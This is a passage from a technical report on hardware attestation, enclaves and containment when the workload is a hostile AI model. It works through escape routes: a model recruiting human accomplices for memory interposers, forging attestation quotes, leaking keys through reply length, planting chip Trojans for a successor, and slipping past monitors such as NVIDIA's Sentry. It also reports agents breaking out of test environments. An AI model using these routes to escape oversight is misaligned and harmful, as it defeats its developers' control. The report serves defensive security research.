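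Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use enclaves so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the machine. Some blockchain networks admit any computer, anywhere, that presents a valid quote. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* estimates that trusted computing helps build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that cloud companies' insiders, suppliers and governments with legal powers can all get physical access to a server.

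Intel disclosed the limits in 2021, and the researchers haven't shown that it broke a promise. But the limits matter to a developer who rents servers and wants to keep its weights from the cloud company, because that company has the easiest physical access. The limits may also last a long time. Intel told Chuang's team that microcode can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so a full fix has to wait for new chips.

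### An attacker without hands

A language model can't install a circuit board, so it needs a person who is deceived, paid or already on its side. Experiments on persuasion suggest that some people would help, though nobody has tested a request to install hardware.

The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls an interposer attack "loud" because somebody has to obtain the equipment, get past guards, install it on a live system and retrieve the data. Several people would know about the attack, and any of them could report it. This argument is good for TEE.fail in a guarded building, but weaker for DDRop, which needs one short visit, and weaker still if the person helping the attacker doesn't know about the attack. A technician with a work order to replace a faulty memory module might install a modified one without suspecting anything. De Meulemeester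 and colleagues list modified modules among the ways an attacker could gain access.

More importantly, the accomplice may not have to enter the building. Intel sells the same processors to everyone. If the key server accepts a quote from any genuine, up-to-date Intel machine, an accomplice can buy one, steal its attestation key at home and use a forged quote to obtain the weight key, however well the developer's own servers are guarded.

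So the guarantee is only as strong as the least protected machine that the verifier accepts. Suppose each accepted machine independently has a one in 100,000 chance of having its key stolen in a given year. By the earlier formula for repeated escape attempts, the chance that at least one key is stolen that year is more than 99.99% if the verifier accepts any of a million machines, but 1% if it accepts only the developer's 1,000. The one in 100,000 is invented, but the real figure would have to be very small for accepting a million machines to be safe.

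Unlike TEE.fail, DDRop requires the altered server itself to produce the false report. An accomplice can still alter a server at home, but a verifier that accepts only listed machines would reject its report. Intel can revoke a key stolen by an attack like TEE.fail once somebody notices the theft, but a DDRop attack may leave no stolen key to look for.

The model has to play some part for any of this to count as its own attack. It might supply the plan and the money, write the software that runs once the board is in place, or send out secrets that the accomplice needs. A model that doesn't communicate with anyone outside its developer has little to offer an accomplice, who could do most of this without it.

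Software can also sometimes carry out attacks that seemed to require physical access. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes an attack in which privileged software rewrites the configuration chip on a memory module, so that the computer detects more memory than it has. Some of the extra addresses lead to memory already in use. Earlier versions of the attack required opening the machine. The researchers demonstrated the new version against Windows protections on consumer memory, not on servers running TDX or SEV-SNP.

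Fabricked is closer to an attack that an escaped model could carry out, since it made writes disappear on AMD servers without physical access. An escaped model that controlled the host should prefer this kind of flaw to an interposer, because it wouldn't have to trust a person to install hardware.

### Guards, inspection and startup checks

Verifiers can guard against a key stolen elsewhere by checking where the machine is as well as what it is. Chuang and colleagues recommend verifying that a server belongs to a secure cloud site or, more strictly, accepting only specific, listed processors in places known to be safe. Several blockchain projects began doing this after TEE.fail. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control.

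An AI developer could do this more easily than a public network can, because it knows which servers it has rented. The list of those servers then becomes part of the trusted computing base, so anyone who can add a machine to it must be subject to the same safeguards as the people who approve reference values.

Startup checks help against a narrower set of attacks. Before enabling an enclave, Intel's firmware tests whether two addresses lead to the same memory, then locks the configuration. This should stop an attacker who has misconfigured a module in advance. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it didn't stop Battering RAM, because that interposer behaves normally during startup and starts redirecting memory only later. The address test also wouldn't detect DDRop, which doesn't rely on duplicate addresses.

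For the machines on the list, that leaves guards, cameras and people who open the servers to inspect them. Inspection has the same effect here as detection had in the earlier calculation about persistence. Checking a guarded site's memory modules at random intervals makes it risky to leave a board in place, but it can't undo a key theft that took a few minutes. Inspections would have to follow every visit, including authorised ones, and the inspector shouldn't be the person who did the maintenance.

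### Trojans in the circuit

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits. Attestation can't detect one, because nothing measures the circuits at the root of trust. A chip with a Trojan still holds a genuine secret from the factory and still produces valid quotes.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how small such a change can be. Manufacturers give regions of silicon their electrical behaviour by adding traces of other elements, called dopants. The researchers altered the dopants in some existing transistors so that the transistors' outputs stayed at a fixed value. They added no transistors or wires, so the chip would look the same under an ordinary optical inspection of its layout.

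One of their examples was the random-number generator in an Intel processor design, which should produce numbers with 128 bits of unpredictability. The change fixed most of the generator's internal state to values the attacker knows and left only *n* bits free. With *n* = 32, the output still passed the generator's built-in test and a standard set of statistical tests. But an attacker making a million guesses per second could try all 2³² possibilities, about 4.3 billion, in 72 minutes. Trying 2¹²⁸ possibilities at that rate would take far longer than the age of the universe. In the running example, a generator like this could make the enclave's new private key guessable, and the quote would still attest to that key.

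*A2*, by Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), describes a hardware Trojan that is more worrying when the workload is hostile, because a program can switch it on. The Trojan is a tiny circuit, added to the chip, that gathers a little electric charge each time a nearby wire changes value. Ordinary programs don't change that wire often enough, so the charge leaks away. A program that runs an unusual sequence of instructions can build up enough charge to trigger the circuit, which then changes one bit in the processor and gives the program the highest privileges.

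Yang and colleagues manufactured a working chip with this Trojan, built around a simple open-source processor. A varied set of ordinary test programs didn't trigger it. The attack required someone at the factory to add the circuit and someone else to run an unprivileged program. A model with a tool for running code can already run such a program. If its server had such a Trojan and the model knew the trigger, no software barrier would reliably contain the model. A2 hasn't been shown on anything as complex as a modern server processor.

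### Finding an altered chip

The most direct way to look for a Trojan is to take a chip apart, photograph its layers with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this method on four chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. They couldn't change finished chips, so one team made small changes to the design files. The other team had to find every difference between the chips and the files.

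They found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small building blocks of a digital circuit, or about one for every 3,000 cells. People can check 500 alarms by hand, but the same rate on a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000.

This is encouraging for older chips, but AI accelerators use much finer processes than 28 nanometres. The method also compares visible shapes, so it might not reveal a change in dopants. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish differently doped regions if the examiner prepares the chip suitably, though this takes more work. The comparison needs a trustworthy design, because a chip made from files that already contain the Trojan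 will match them.

In that case, somebody has to search the design, which is written in a language much like program code. In *Unleashing GHOST*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) had language models insert Trojans into three small designs. The best model, GPT-4, produced a working Trojan in about 89% of attempts, and one machine-learning detection tool missed every working Trojan the models produced. In *TrojanWhisper* (2024), the same researchers asked models to find Trojans in similar designs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro detected all of them with no false alarms. When the researchers renamed variables and rearranged the code, Gemini still found them all, but GPT-4o missed about one in seven.

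Those models are far behind current ones, so the results probably understate what both attackers and defenders can do now. The designs were also tiny compared with a processor, and evading one tool is a weak test. The two papers suggest that models can help both sides, but they don't show which side gains more.

### AI systems that design chips

Companies already use AI to design the chips that run AI. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 in the running example, contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. Google DeepMind has used AlphaChip to arrange the blocks on several generations of Google's accelerator, the TPU. Both systems are narrow optimisers that search for smaller or faster layouts. They don't read English, and there is no reason to think they could form a plan.

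Language models have a growing role too. NVIDIA's ChipNeMo, from 2023, answers engineers' questions, summarises bug reports and writes scripts for design tools. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a coding agent built on Gemini models, proposed changing the design code of an arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits. Google says it verified the change and put the circuit into an upcoming TPU.

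OpenAI made a similar claim when it announced a chip with Broadcom in October 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI's models had found substantial savings in chip area, and that human experts would have reached the same optimisations perhaps a month later. These accounts all come from companies with a reason to advertise their AI, and none gives much detail, but they show that a language model's output can end up in the chips that later models run on.

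### Planting a weakness for a successor

It is conjecture that a model would use this position to plant a weakness for a later model to exploit. There is no public evidence that any model has tried, and several things would have to go right for an attempt to succeed.

To sabotage attestation through the chip's design, the model would need to work on a part that attestation depends on. Optimizing an arithmetic circuit doesn't give it access to the random-number generator, the memory controller or the processor that derives attestation keys. Those parts are a small share of the chip, so a company can keep the model away from them, or have people write them, with little extra effort.

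The change would then have to pass review. Engineers simulate the design, and tools check mathematically that a rewritten circuit computes the same function as the original. This equivalence checking is a strong defence against the kind of change that AlphaEvolve proposed, where there is a trusted original to compare with, but it does not help with a new circuit. It also covers only logic. Two circuits can compute the same function while one of them leaks a key through its power use. Another of Becker's examples was a Trojan of this type, and an equivalence check would pass it. Engineers would need separate leakage tests, which they are more likely to run on security circuits than elsewhere.

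Timing is another obstacle. A new processor commonly takes two to four years from early design to large shipments, and manufacturing alone takes months. A weakness that a model planted today would reach data centres around the end of the decade, when the developer would probably have retired that model. To use the weakness, a successor would have to share the original model's aims and know the weakness was there. It might find a hint hidden in design files or documentation, or guess what the earlier model would have done, but the original model could not rely on either.

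A successor model might not need an earlier one to plant flaws for it. The speculative-execution leaks in Intel, AMD and ARM processors came from ordinary engineering decisions, and people took decades to notice them. A capable later model that searched for accidental flaws like these would probably find some, so the conjecture about planted flaws is less important than it first appears. If it ever came true, though, the slow hardware schedule would also work against defenders. A company might be able to disable the affected feature, but it can't patch a transistor, so otherwise the weakness would stay until somebody replaced the hardware.

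### Trusted factories and sampling

The United States Department of Defense has bought sensitive chips from accredited "trusted" suppliers since the 2000s. This reduces the number of people who could alter a chip at the factory. But very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so a buyer of AI accelerators can't simply choose an accredited one. Split manufacturing is a compromise in which an advanced factory makes the transistors and a trusted one adds some of the wiring. This makes it harder for the advanced factory to work out which transistors do what. Neither approach protects against a Trojan that is already in the design.

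Buyers can also take a sample of finished chips apart. How well this works depends on how many chips the attacker altered. If examination always finds a Trojan, the same formula gives the approximate chance that a random sample includes at least one altered chip:

| Share of chips altered | Sample of 1 | Sample of 10 | Sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
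| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A factory prints every chip of a given design from the same set of masks, so a Trojan in the masks is in every chip. In principle, one thorough examination of a single chip would be enough to find it. But the examination may miss it, and examining more chips the same way doesn't help much, because a change that the microscope can't show in one chip won't be visible in the others. Using several different methods on a few chips is better than using one method on many.

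An attacker who swaps a few chips during delivery is harder to catch by sampling, because examining a chip destroys it and the altered chips are probably among those still in service. The buyer can make this attack harder by not telling suppliers which chips will go to which customer. If the attacker can't tell which server will hold the valuable model, it has to alter many more chips to be confident of reaching that server, and sampling becomes effective again.

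## Designs that treat the workload as hostile

A chip built exactly as designed protects a hostile model as well as it protects an honest one. Containing the model requires an additional safeguard, such as a sandbox or a separate processor that the model can't reach.

### Sandboxes inside and around the enclave

Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) designed *Ryoan* for customers who want to send private data, such as genetic records, to a company but trust neither its program nor the machine it runs on. The program runs in an SGX enclave that keeps the host out, and a sandbox isolates the program from everything else. The attestation quote identifies the sandbox, so the customer can rely on the sandbox without seeing the company's code.

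Ryoan follows Lampson's rules for confinement closely. The program has to read a whole request before it answers, and the length of its answer depends only on the length of the request. The sandbox then resets the program so that it keeps no data from the request. Ryoan handles Lampson's rule about permitted outputs, which seemed impossible to apply to a language model, by encrypting the answer so that only the customer can read it. The company therefore learns nothing from any data the program hides in the text.

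Fixing the length of replies matters because an eavesdropper can see the size of an encrypted message. If a chatbot can choose any length up to 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), the length of each reply can carry about 11 bits (log₂ 2,000 ≈ 11). A hostile model could then pass a 256-bit key to the cloud company in 24 replies. Padding every reply to 2,000 tokens closes that channel but means sending a lot of padding.

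This design works well for private chat but not for agents. A web search has to reach the search engine in readable form, so the model can leak a secret by putting it in the query. An agent also can't work on a task for days if the sandbox wipes its memory after each request. Ryoan also doesn't block signals sent through shared hardware such as the cache.

*SGXJail*, by Weiser, Mayr and colleagues (2019), sandboxes the enclave to protect the application that hosts it. Three of its four authors had built the malicious enclave that took over its host application. SGXJail moves the enclave into a separate process, leaves it a small shared area for messages, and restricts the requests that process can make to the operating system. The enclave can still send harmful messages through the shared area, so the application has to check what it receives.

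A confidential virtual machine is already separated from the host. Operators can extend this separation by confining QEMU, the program that supplies the virtual devices, so that a model that takes over QEMU gains little. But the VMScape attack read QEMU's memory without taking over QEMU, and a sandbox wouldn't have prevented that. Stopping such leaks requires changes to the processor.

### Processors that keep enclaves apart

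*Sanctum* (Costan, Lebedev and Devadas, 2016) is a processor design that assumes malicious enclaves may run alongside honest ones. It divides main memory into regions, each with its own part of the shared cache, and gives every enclave whole regions, so one enclave's memory accesses can't push another's data out of that cache. A small trusted program called the security monitor checks the operating system's allocations and clears what an enclave has left in a processor core before another program uses that core.

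Sanctum's prototype used a simple core that does little speculative execution, the guessing ahead that Spectre and Foreshadow exploit. *MI6* (Bourgeat, Lebedev and colleagues, 2019) extends the design to a processor that speculates heavily, as server chips do. It separates the queues and buffers that carry memory requests, and adds an instruction that wipes a core's internal state.

| Design | What it separates | What it still trusts | Measured cost |
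|---|---|---|---|
| Ryoan | The program from everyone but its customer | SGX and the sandbox's own code | From tens of per cent more running time to several times as much, with some hardware costs simulated |
| SGXJail | The enclave from the application that loaded it | The host's operating system | Small for long computations, because the cost falls on calls into and out of the enclave |
| Sanctum | Enclaves from one another and from the operating system | The processor and the security monitor | A few per cent of speed and circuit area |
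| MI6 | The same, on a processor that speculates | The same | 16.4% slower on average |

MI6 slowed standard test programs by a sixth on an emulated processor. That slowdown would be expensive for a company with thousands of servers, but the design protects against leaks that nobody has discovered yet, which Intel's patches to the TDX module can't do.

Neither processor is a product, and neither includes a GPU. Both designs leave out physical attacks and leaks through power use. MI6 would stop a hostile model from spying on a neighbouring workload, but if the model's enclave is allowed to send messages, the model can still put secrets in them.

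### A machine of its own

A developer can get some of the same benefit from ordinary processors by giving the model the whole machine, so that there are no other customers' workloads for it to spy on. This costs little for a large model, which needs all of a server's GPUs anyway.

The model still shares the processor with the host's software and, on an Intel server, with the enclave that signs quotes. A designer can keep the attestation key on a separate chip and do the signing there, so that another leak from the main processor's cache, like Foreshadow, can't reveal the key. Many computers already have such a chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores measurements and signs them with a key that never leaves it.

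But a separate signer relies on the main processor's firmware to report what is running. If the firmware reports a false measurement, the signer will put a valid signature on a false quote. On AMD servers, Fabricked exploited a similar dependence by giving the security processor a false view of memory. The design also has to tie the signer to one particular processor. Otherwise an attacker could use a signer from a well-behaved machine to attest to a different one, much as TEE.fail used a GPU attestation from another computer. And if the two chips communicate over wires on the motherboard, someone with physical access can tamper with those wires.

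### NVIDIA's watchdog on a separate processor

A separate chip can also guard the workload. NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several AI companies reported that agents had broken out of test environments. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) compares the approach to that of web browsers, which made the internet safer by isolating each page instead of relying on web developers to behave.

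The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes on the main processor. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a data processing unit with its own processor and memory, and is supposed to keep working even if an agent takes over the host. In a more detailed post from October, NVIDIA (2026) explains that the BlueField-4 is on the only path between the computer running the agent and the model that directs it. Sentry decrypts the traffic on that path, checks requests against the operator's rules and can cut the agent off.

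This arrangement assumes that the agent's tools and the model are on different machines. In the running example they share a virtual machine, so the developer would have to separate them before Sentry could sit between them. Cutting the connection would then stop the model from acting through the tools.

NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano said the platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaching Hugging Face if AI labs had used it early on to evaluate models (ETV Bharat, *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue*, 2026). Boitano was judging his own company's product, and nobody has published a test of his claim. Misconfiguration contributed to the 2026 breaches, and an operator can misconfigure Sentry too.

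Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the platform a "step in the right direction" in the same article. But he asked how anyone would choose a good policy for it, because an agent needs real access to be useful and the minimum is hard to work out. If the policy allows too much, the agent can do harm without breaking it, however reliably the chip enforces it.

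Sentry was also less widely available than the launch might suggest. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes it as part of a reference design, a plan for others to build from, that requires supported hardware. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it an optional layer. NVIDIA lists more than 100 organisations working with the platform as a whole, so some may be using only OpenShell.

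NVIDIA says that Sentry can quarantine an agent in milliseconds. If that takes five milliseconds and the agent has a connection of 10 gigabits per second, about 6 megabytes could get out first. That is a tiny fraction of a terabyte of model weights, which would take more than 13 minutes to send. But a 256-bit key could be sent in about 26 billionths of a second, so Sentry would have to recognise the key and block it before it left.

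The chip's position also leaves gaps in the traffic it can monitor. NVIDIA says that the BlueField-4 controls all network traffic to and from the computer, partly by setting rules that other network cards enforce. WWT, which resells NVIDIA's equipment, points out that direct links between GPUs in a rack don't cross the BlueField-4, and neither does traffic on InfiniBand, a fast network used for training. Two copies of a model might therefore communicate without the chip monitoring them, though they would still need another route to reach the internet.

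### The trust that moves to the second chip

Because Sentry is separate from the host, the operator has to trust the BlueField-4 and its firmware, rather than the host's software, to guard the agent. Eclypsium has already defeated the startup protections of the BlueField-4's predecessor, the BlueField-3.

The second chip can also read a lot of data. Sentry decrypts the traffic it inspects, so anyone who takes it over can read that traffic. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes another component that reads selected parts of the host's memory directly, with no software on the host. Confidential virtual machines are designed to prevent devices from doing this. A developer who combined such a component with a confidential virtual machine would presumably have to either block it from reading the virtual machine's memory or give it access and add its chip to the trusted computing base.

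A second chip that reads decrypted traffic strengthens confinement but weakens secrecy. Suppose each barrier independently has a 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. To send data out, a hostile agent has to get past both its sandbox and the second chip, and the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. An outsider who wants to read users' prompts can attack either the enclave or the second chip, and the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, compared with 5% for the enclave alone. A chip that only counted and blocked encrypted traffic wouldn't weaken secrecy, but it also couldn't tell a permitted request from a forbidden one.

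Independence is harder to assume when one company makes everything. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") notes that NVIDIA supplies both the machines that run the agents and the machine that watches them, and that it is still unclear how reliably Sentry will recognise misbehaviour. The BlueField can prove its own state by attestation, but according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* (2026), the reference values come from an NVIDIA service. An attacker with influence inside NVIDIA could therefore threaten the GPU, the BlueField and the BlueField's attestation. An operator could reduce this risk by using a second chip from another maker, just as diversity helps with verifiers.

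Management software can undermine good hardware as well. A week before the launch, NVIDIA disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in a different product that automates server management. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that the worst scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and came from login credentials written into the code. If a guard's management software had a flaw like that, a hostile model on the same network might be able to change the rules the guard enforces.

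### Limits on what comes out

Ryoan hides the model's answers from the company, but a developer often needs to read them. The developer can't fix the content of the answers in advance but can limit how much information they contain. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes this limit a central defence. The standard is a first draft from a non-profit task force, written for AI labs that need to withstand the most capable states. Its assumed attacker is an operation of about 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion.

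The standard keeps the weights on an isolated network in a single building. The standard's term for this network is "Weight Enclave", though it is not an enclave in the hardware sense. Hardware at the network's boundary limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights out would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

The standard does not specify how low the cap should be. In the table, each output token is a 17-bit number, which is enough for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, and each user receives 30 tokens per second.

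| Cap on outgoing data | Users served at once | Time to send a terabyte of weights | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 million | 2.2 hours | Under a microsecond |
| 1 megabit per second | 2,000 | 93 days | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 10 kilobits per second | 20 | 25 years | 26 milliseconds |

A connection of 1 megabit per second is enough for the model to serve a large research staff, but stealing the weights would take three months of its full capacity. Hiding the weights in 1% of the model's output would take about 25 years. If the model could compress itself to a quarter of its size, these times would also fall to a quarter, and the copy might still work well.

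The cap limits the total data sent across the boundary, so 300 copies of the model can't send more than one copy could. But any cap loose enough to be useful would let a key through, so the developer still has to keep the key that decrypts the weights away from the model.

A narrower interface limits output more sharply. For example, a developer could use a model to find mistakes in a 10,000-line program and let it reply only with a line number and one of 16 types of mistake. Each finding would carry at most log₂ 10,000 + log₂ 16, or about 17 bits, so a hostile model would need at least 15 findings to send a 256-bit key, and the developer could check whether each one was real. But the model couldn't explain its findings or suggest repairs, which would remove much of its usefulness, and an engineer might need an hour to find a mistake again from its line number.

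Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within a cap. A lab can delete the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the building. If nine-tenths of the tokens are reasoning, the lab can then serve ten times as many people under the same cap. The model can also send a short plan to a weaker model outside, which carries it out. Training one model across several buildings would be harder, because each site would have to send its updates on encrypted disks. According to the standard, such training may be infeasible.

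The standard also forbids interactive coding on the network that holds the weights, which may do more against a hostile model than the cap does. Only signed code that has passed testing can run there, and experiments that a model writes run on confined machines elsewhere. In the running example, the model can run commands in the same virtual machine as its decrypted weights. Under this rule, it would have to send those commands, subject to the cap, to a machine that holds no weights or keys.

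### What the SL5 standard asks of AI chips

Thiergart and colleagues also want the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the model, to protect itself without help from the CPU. They wrote this requirement with a compromised host in mind, but it would also help against a model that had taken over its virtual machine. Such a model would control the CPU side of the system and could otherwise reconfigure the GPU. The last column draws on the standard's own assessment and on Gu and colleagues' and Nertney and Mandakolathur's accounts of NVIDIA's chips.

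| What the standard requires | NVIDIA's current chips |
|---|---|
| An identity fixed at manufacture, with attestation | The H100 has a certified key and signs a report |
| Firmware that the maker has signed | The H100 checks signatures as it starts |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Blackwell encrypts them; Hopper doesn't |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | Not met: Blackwell depends on the CPU's enclave |
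| Signature checks on all code, down to single operations | Not met: code verification also depends on the CPU's enclave |
| Protection against harmful sequences of approved operations | Not met |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Not shown: vendors exclude sophisticated physical attacks |

The requirement about sequences matters because someone who controls the order of approved operations might combine them to move secret data out, even if each is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the CPU and whose firmware checks the order of tasks. Developers could instead merge many small operations into larger programs and verify those. That wouldn't require new chips, but it would make the software more complicated.

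Meeting the remaining requirements will take years because designers have to build them into the silicon. The task force wants labs to be able to reach this security level by 2028 or 2029, and lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

The draft offers much less on misaligned models. It describes them as "a distinct form of insider threat" that might sabotage research or copy themselves out. This version contains no measures specific to them, on the grounds that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against misaligned models.

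The overlap covers the cap, the signed code and the separate machines. The standard requires shielded racks partly because an advanced model might signal by modulating a computer's radio emissions. The shielding must weaken a signal by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

But the overlap does not extend to vetting people. The standard has five levels of vetting for staff, the highest of which includes interviews and continuous monitoring, but it has no equivalent for a model. It is mainly meant for a lab whose models do most of its AI research, so the insiders doing most of that work would be the least vetted. Requiring two people to approve an operation on the weights also helps less if both rely on the model's account of it.

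*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible work on AI security, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts. Studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a security company that could profit from several of the recommendations. Still, the ranking suggests that the field wants threat models for a hostile workload and doesn't yet have them.

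### The example server, hardened

In a normal deployment, the model and its tools run in one confidential virtual machine, an enclave on the same processor signs the attestation quotes, and the key server accepts any genuine, up-to-date machine.

A hardened design could combine the ideas above with defences from earlier sections. The model gets a whole machine to itself but no tools, and its commands go to a second machine that holds no weights or keys. The loader erases the weight key before the model starts. Only a privileged layer beneath the model can request quotes, which a separate chip signs. Another chip, from a different maker, caps the outgoing data without decrypting it. The key server consults several independently written verifiers, which accept only listed machines in a guarded building.

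| Assumption | Normal server | Hardened server | What happens to the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's behaviour follows from the measured code | The model can act directly through its tools | The model can only send text through a cap | Weakened |
| The workload can't reach the TCB through its interfaces | A model that takes over the kernel can call the TDX module and GPU firmware | The model starts with no way to run code there, and has fewer devices to attack | Weakened |
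| The attestation key doesn't leak | The signer shares a processor with the model | The signer has its own chip | Removed for leaks through the shared processor; otherwise moved to the signing chip |
| Firmware is authentic and current | CPU, GPU and host firmware | The same, plus firmware on two more chips | Moved in part, and the list is longer |
| The verifier and its reference values are right | One verifier | Several verifiers and a list of machines | Weakened, but partly moved to whoever keeps the list |
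| Signers and keyholders are honest | One approver may be enough | Several approvers and a delay; the chip makers' staff as before | Weakened for the developer's staff only |
| Nobody tampers physically | An accomplice can use any accepted machine, anywhere | An accomplice has to get into one building | Weakened, and moved to guards and inspectors |
| The chip is as designed | One flawed chip can be enough | The cap still works if the CPU is flawed | Weakened for confinement; unchanged for secrecy |

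These designs don't fully remove any assumption. In the third row, they remove only one route to the key. The biggest gains are still where they are most needed, in the first three rows, because a hostile model faces those assumptions first.

A model trying to give its weights to the cloud company can, on the normal server, take over the virtual machine, find the 32-byte weight key in memory and send it out. On the hardened server, the key is gone and the model can't run commands. It would have to find a flaw it can trigger just by producing text, or send the weights themselves through the cap. It isn't clear that a model could read its own weights without running code.

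The other rows show the design's drawbacks. The two extra chips add two suppliers whose firmware needs patching and whose staff could make a mistake or take a bribe. If that firmware is kept small, reviewers could examine all of it and perhaps prove parts of it correct. The second machine also needs protection, because the model's commands run there. If the model breaks out of that machine, it won't find its weights but may be able to reach the internet.

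The developer could do much of this with existing equipment. Moving the tools, erasing the key, capping the output and listing the machines require engineering work and some loss of convenience. Moving the signer off the processor is harder, because Intel's signing enclave and AMD's security processor are both on the same chip as the workload. A GPU that enforces its own isolation would also require new hardware.

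## What formal proof and cryptography can add

Sandboxes, separate chips and output caps make an attack less likely to succeed, but a more capable model has a better chance against each of them. A mathematical proof holds however capable the attacker is. If it shows that no sequence of inputs can make a device release its key, there is no such sequence for the attacker to find.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds a research programme on this idea. It proposes hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it obeys a formal specification. An untrusted AI may write both the program and the proof. People keep control of the specification and the proof checker, which can be tiny because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker for one general system of mathematics takes about 300 lines of Python.

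Formal proof would help with the hidden flaws a model might leave in a verifier or a loader. Nobody would need to guess whether a flaw was deliberate, because code that broke the specification would have no valid proof. Flaws in anything the specification didn't cover would still get through.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is sufficient. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. So if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. The logic is valid, but both the proof and the violation may be too hard for anyone to find, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. The bigger problem is that the attacker is dealing with a physical machine, and the theorem only concerns a set of axioms.

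*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) makes that dependence explicit. Its framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, and the guarantee holds relative to the world model.

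Proof could help attestation by providing a better container for the model. Neither paper offers a proof that today's language models are harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of their proved systems will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify.

### Kernels and enclaves with proofs

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers completed a machine-checked proof in 2009 that its code, about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. The project took roughly 20 person-years. Intel added four times as many lines to the TDX module in a single version, so at the same rate a proof for the additions alone would take about 80 person-years. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce that effort.

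Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues applied the method to enclaves in *Komodo* (2017). Intel manages SGX enclaves with a mixture of silicon and microcode that outsiders can't inspect. Komodo gives this job to a small privileged program, called a monitor, on an ARM processor. A machine-checked proof shows that neither the operating system nor another enclave can read or alter an enclave's contents. The proof also rules out a leak that affects SGX, in which a hostile operating system causes page faults and learns from them which memory the enclave is using.

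The verified monitor was also easier to change than hardware. Ferraiuolo and colleagues added dynamic memory management and proved the new version correct in about six person-months. Intel had specified a similar feature for SGX three years earlier and still hadn't announced a processor with it.

But Komodo's monitor and enclaves use only one processor core, and the proof covers a report that another enclave on the same machine can check. The team left the signing of quotes for a remote verifier to another enclave, which it hadn't written.

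Later projects came closer to the running example. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (2022) verified an early version of the firmware for Arm's counterpart to TDX, including code that runs on several cores at once. *VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) verified a security module that runs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, beneath the guest's own kernel. The hardened server needs a privileged layer in that position to stop the model from requesting quotes. Neither proof covers Intel's TDX module, AMD's security processor or NVIDIA's GPU firmware.

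### One theorem, and what it assumes

In *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (2017), Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues proved three properties of an idealised enclave machine, then showed that their models of SGX and the Sanctum processor have the same properties against stated adversaries. According to *Cerberus* (2022), which extends the work to enclaves that share memory, the result means that an enclave on a remote machine behaves as its program specifies and that its contents stay secret from a defined class of adversaries.

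To see what that involves, let *e* be the enclave's state, *O* the list of operations the adversary can perform, and *obs* everything the adversary can observe. Roughly, the three properties are:

- **Integrity.** Run the enclave twice from the same *e* with the same inputs. Whatever operations from *O* the adversary performs in each run, *e* passes through the same states.
- **Confidentiality.** Run it twice with different secrets in *e*, but with the same adversary operations and the same enclave outputs. Then *obs* is the same in both runs.
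- **Measurement.** Two enclaves with the same measurement started with the same contents.

So an adversary limited to the listed operations can't change the enclave's state or learn anything about it beyond its outputs. Each part of this rests on an assumption about the real machine, and earlier sections described attacks that violate most of them:

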